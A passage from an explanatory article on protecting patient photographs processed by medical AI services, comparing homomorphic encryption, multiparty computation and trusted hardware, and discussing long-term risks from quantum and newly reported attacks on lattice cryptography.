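The errors are necessary for security because without them, anyone who knew what a few pairs encrypted could work out the key with school algebra. Real systems use a key of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Finding it from many slightly wrong equations is a problem called learning with errors (LWE), which cryptographers believe is very hard.

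### Why a neural network is harder

A neural network mostly computes weighted sums, which suit homomorphic encryption. Between the sums, many networks apply a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The company cannot see whether an encrypted number is positive. It can only add and multiply, so it has to replace ReLU with a polynomial.

For inputs between −1 and 1, the best quadratic by least squares is about

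0.09 + 0.5*x* + 0.47*x*².

At *x* = 0.5 the approximation gives 0.46, close to the correct 0.5, but at *x* = −4 it gives about 5.6, when the correct answer is 0. Developers therefore have to know in advance how large the numbers inside the network will get. A patient with an unusual tumour might produce larger numbers than any training case did, so a clinic should test an encrypted model on rare cases separately.

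A longer polynomial fits better but needs more multiplications in a row, and multiplying two encrypted numbers increases the error quickly. Before the error gets too large, the company can reduce it by running the decryption procedure on encrypted data, using an encrypted copy of the key. This step, called bootstrapping, is slow.

Computing on encrypted data has become much faster. *CryptoNets* (Gilad-Bachrach, Dowlin and colleagues, 2016) replaced the network's usual activation function with a simple square and read handwritten digits with 99% accuracy. A batch of up to 4,096 digits took about 250 seconds. *Low-Complexity Deep Convolutional Neural Networks on Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022) ran a 20-layer network on small colour pictures of everyday objects. Its accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 91.5% without encryption, but each picture took about 38 minutes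 on one processor core. *HyPHEN* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2024) reduced the time for a network of this size to 1.4 seconds and classified larger photographs with an 18-layer network in 14.7 seconds.

A 15-second wait would be acceptable for a referral to an eye clinic, but not for guiding a live stroke examination at 25 frames per second. Encryption also makes the data much larger. Suppose each encrypted block consists of two lists of 32,768 numbers, each 800 bits long, and holds 16,384 pixel values. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels then needs ten blocks, or about 65 megabytes, compared with 0.15 megabytes before encryption.

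Comparing embeddings takes much less computation because it needs one round of multiplications and a sum. *Secure Face Matching Using Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Boddeti, 2018) compared encrypted face embeddings of 512 numbers in 0.01 seconds per pair, with 16 kilobytes per embedding and little loss of accuracy. At that speed, a search through 10,000 patients would take 100 seconds. The masks in the federated GestaltMatcher service serve a similar purpose. In Boddeti's system, someone still has to compute the embedding from an unencrypted photograph. *CryptoFace* (Ao and Boddeti, 2025) performs that step on encrypted data too. It divides the face into patches and runs a small network on each, which keeps the number of successive multiplications low.

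Homomorphic encryption keeps the photograph secret from the company, but the hospital still has to trust the company to run the right model. Basic homomorphic encryption does not reveal whether the company ran a cheaper model or returned an encrypted guess.

### Splitting a secret among several computers

Secure multiparty computation divides the data so that no single computer holds anything meaningful. Suppose three hospitals want to know how many patients with a rare syndrome they have in total, without revealing their own numbers. Each hospital splits its number into three random-looking shares, which add up to the number when only the last two digits of the sum are kept, and sends one share to each of three servers.

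| | True number | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 12 | 45 | 81 | 86 |
| Hospital B | 7 | 30 | 62 | 15 |
| Hospital C | 20 | 71 | 9 | 40 |
| Total (last two digits) | 39 | 46 | 52 | 41 |

Each server publishes only its total. The three totals add up to 139, and the last two digits give the answer, 39. Server 1 received 45 from hospital A, but this fits every possible number of patients equally well. Combining the data from all three servers could reveal hospital A's number, but the data from servers 1 and 2 alone reveals nothing about it beyond what the final answer does.

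Hospitals can split the pixels of a photograph in the same way. The servers can compute weighted sums on their own shares, but they must exchange messages to multiply two secret numbers or check whether a secret number is positive. These exchanges let them compute ReLU without a polynomial, but create much more data traffic.

An early medical system of this kind was PriMIA, which Kaissis, Ziller and colleagues described in *End-to-end privacy preserving deep learning on multi-institutional medical imaging* (2021). Its network classified children's chest radiographs as normal, bacterial pneumonia or viral pneumonia. PriMIA combined federated training with differential privacy and hid each hospital's updates. It then used multiparty computation to diagnose new radiographs without revealing them to the model's owner or the model to the hospital. The researchers found that the network performed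 about as well as ones trained without these protections.

In the same year, Soin, Bhatu and colleagues, in *Multi-institution encrypted medical imaging AI validation without data sharing*, tested a 121-layer network on 1,149 chest radiographs from seven sites in the United States and India. Their software, CrypTFlow2, works with two parties, the hospital and the company. AUROC did not differ significantly between the protected and ordinary versions for any diagnosis. This is better evidence for medical use than tests on everyday photographs, because the small rounding errors did not significantly change the results on real patients.

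The main burden is the amount of data exchanged. *Cheetah* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) ran a 50-layer network on one picture over a long-distance connection in under 2.5 minutes and exchanged just under 2.3 gigabytes of data. Huang and colleagues found that CrypTFlow2 needed about 13 times as much, or roughly 30 gigabytes. A clinic processing one picture for each of 100 patients a day would exchange about 230 gigabytes daily using Cheetah and 3,000 using CrypTFlow2.

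Both systems assume that the two parties follow the procedure and only try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. A party that deliberately sends wrong numbers might learn more. Three-server systems also assume that the servers' owners don't combine their shares, so a hospital gains little if one cloud company runs all three.

### Trusting a chip

With trusted hardware, the processor keeps the photograph encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area of the chip, which the cloud company's staff and software cannot read. Before sending the photograph, the hospital requests a signed statement from the chip identifying the program running in the protected area. The chip signs this statement with a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer. If the signature is valid and the program is the expected one, the hospital sends the photograph over an encrypted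 connection that ends inside the protected area.

The model runs on ordinary numbers, so it needs no polynomials and its accuracy should not change. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU*, tested language models on a graphics card with this protection and found a slowdown below 7% for most typical requests, mainly from moving data to and from the card. A model that reads photographs moves more data for each calculation, so its slowdown could be larger. Network traffic hardly increases.

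In return, the hospital has to trust the chip's manufacturer and design. Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* (2025) that an attacker can extract the secret keys behind the signed statements by putting a device that costs less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory. With those keys, the attacker can make an unprotected computer look like a protected one, and the hospital would send it the photographs. The attack needs physical access to the server, so a dishonest data centre is a greater danger than a distant hacker, and hospitals buy this protection partly to guard against dishonest data centres.

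For a model that reads ordinary clinical photographs, trusted hardware is the easiest of these methods to use because it adds little delay and requires no changes to the network. A hospital that cannot accept any risk from the cloud company's staff would do better with homomorphic encryption or multiparty computation, if it can tolerate a longer delay.

### What the answer still reveals

When Yang and colleagues introduced their digital mask, they wrote that homomorphic encryption and federated learning "do not safeguard privacy well" because both methods are vulnerable to model inversion or reconstruction attacks. In model inversion, an attacker uses a model's answers, or the model itself, to work out what its training data looked like.

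The criticism of federated learning is fair if hospitals send their updates without noise or masks, but it is misleading for homomorphic encryption. The company sees only encrypted numbers, so it cannot invert the answers. The hospital that decrypts the answers could attempt model inversion, but it could also do so if the company ran the model without encryption. To limit what the answers reveal about the training patients, the developer would have to train the model with differential privacy, as in PriMIA.

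One popular kind of homomorphic encryption, which gives slightly inexact results, can fail to protect data when decrypted results are shared (Li and Micciancio, 2021, *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*). The size of the error depends on the secret key, so someone who sees both the decrypted results and the encrypted data can sometimes calculate the key. A hospital that returns raw decrypted results to the company, for example to report a fault, could therefore expose its photographs. Adding a little random noise to the results before sharing them prevents the attack.

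The digital mask has no key, and anyone who receives a masked video can watch it, although Yang and colleagues also write that the mask can "encrypt" data before it goes to the cloud. This is useful for a doctor who needs to see the eyelids on a video call. But the mask gives little protection against a cloud company that compares one mask with another, as Meeus and colleagues did. Homomorphic encryption would hide even the masked video from the company.

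The answer an encrypted service returns can itself be sensitive. If it names a rare syndrome, whoever decrypts it learns the diagnosis. If it is an embedding, they may be able to reconstruct the patient's face from it.

### Copies that thieves keep for later

An eavesdropper who cannot decrypt a photograph today can store it in case they can decrypt it later. According to Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*, the US National Security Agency (NSA) says adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once the capabilities become available". Medical photographs are vulnerable to this because they stay sensitive for a long time. A credit card number expires within a few years, but a child's genetic syndrome lasts for life and may also reveal something about relatives.

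The cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule of thumb compares three periods. Data is at risk if

*x* + *y* > *z*,

where *x* is how long the data must stay secret, *y* is how long the hospital needs to change its encryption, and *z* is how long it will take attackers to break the present kind. If a child's photograph must stay private for 70 years and the change takes five, the photograph is at risk unless the present encryption lasts 75 years.

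The weak point is usually the step where two computers agree on a key. A large quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic curves, the common methods for this step, and then read everything that followed in the recorded connection. Ciphers such as AES are much safer. The best known general quantum attack would reduce the work of finding a 256-bit key from 2²⁵⁶ steps to about 2¹²⁸, which is still out of reach. A stolen disk protected with AES should therefore stay unreadable, unless the thief also took a copy of its key encrypted with RSA.

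Attackers may be able to break some current encryption without a quantum computer. On 2 December 2026, three US agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some encryption now in use, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to remove several methods, including some that protect websites. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the engineer Valsorda (2026) infers from the NSA's list that the common 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. Matishak and Martin point out that the guidance does not say anyone has broken or weakened those methods. But a hospital loses little by acting on the warning, because a replacement is already available. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, notes that most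 web servers and browsers support ML-KEM, a US standard for agreeing on keys that is meant to resist quantum computers.

### A new attack on lattices

Like homomorphic encryption, ML-KEM relies on a form of the LWE problem, in which the equations to be solved are slightly wrong. Cryptographers call it a lattice problem because it can be described geometrically using regular grids of points, called lattices. On 30 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some lattice problems.

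The attack exploits a shortcut that makes this kind of encryption faster. In plain LWE, every equation needs its own list of random numbers, while the structured version makes many lists from one. For example, it turns (3, 8, 5, 1) into (−1, 3, 8, 5) by moving every number one place to the right and bringing the last one to the front with its sign changed. A list of 1,024 numbers can replace about a million. Cryptographers call the length of the list the degree, *n*. The lists made from one starting list form a block. The structured problem is called Ring-LWE when it uses one block and Module-LWE when it uses several, and the number of blocks is the rank, *k*.

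According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers who review such discoveries, the attack takes about

*n*^(poly(*k*) log *n*)

steps, where poly(*k*) is some polynomial in *k*. For a fixed *k* this grows much more slowly with *n* than cryptographers had expected. If the exponent were simply log₂ *n*, raising *n* from 256 to 32,768 would raise the number of steps from 2⁶⁴ to 2²²⁵. If the number of steps were 2ⁿ, it would rise from 2²⁵⁶ to 2³²⁷⁶⁸.

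The new attack would take far more computation than that simple formula suggests. CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few for it to break the weakest version of ML-KEM, which has *n* = 256. Older attacks need much less computation, and even those are impractical. ML-KEM's stronger versions increase *k*, not *n*, so the new attack gains little as the standard scales up. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards and urged organisations to speed up their move to them, starting with high-risk systems.

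Anthropic itself said the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". Before the paper appeared, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson went further, writing in *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) that nobody could still consider Ring-LWE and Module-LWE hard for quantum computers. His later update, quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026), is more cautious. It says the effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether someone can reduce the computation needed for a higher rank.

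### What this means for homomorphic encryption

The most widely used kinds of homomorphic encryption rely on Ring-LWE. They use the lowest ranks and very long lists, often with degree *n* between 8,192 and 65,536, because long lists hold more pixels and leave room for larger errors. Ryan gives degrees of only 256 to 1,024 for the standards. The new attack improves most on what cryptographers expected when the degree is large, and homomorphic encryption doesn't have a high rank to protect it.

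That is a reason for concern, but it does not show that anyone could break an encrypted photograph, even with a quantum computer. CIRG says the attack covers "some versions" of Ring-LWE, and it estimates the computation needed to attack the NIST standards, not homomorphic encryption. Ryan explains that the sizes of the numbers and errors also strongly affect whether an attack succeeds, and homomorphic encryption differs from the standards in both. Someone would have to estimate the computation needed to attack homomorphic encryption at its usual settings.

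Reassuringly, Anthropic also found no better attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattice systems. Some of its results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. Developers could build homomorphic encryption on those, but it would be slower and the encrypted photographs would be even larger. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that stress-testing makes cryptography stronger. She has an interest in the outcome because she co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells software for computing on encrypted data. Still, a problem does deserve more trust after it has survived a determined attack.

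A company that offers homomorphic encryption receives every encrypted photograph, so if it keeps copies and someone later breaks Ring-LWE, it can read them all. In the three-hospital example, by contrast, no computer, however powerful, can recover the number from two of the three shares. But an eavesdropper who recorded all the connections and later broke their encryption could collect all three shares.

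For data that must stay private for decades, a hospital can require the company to delete encrypted photographs after each diagnosis, though it cannot easily check that the company does so. For the hospital's network connections, CIRG recommends combining two encryption methods that rely on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both, and building systems in which engineers can replace either method quickly. Changing the encryption protects only what the hospital sends or stores from then on, not copies that somebody has already taken.
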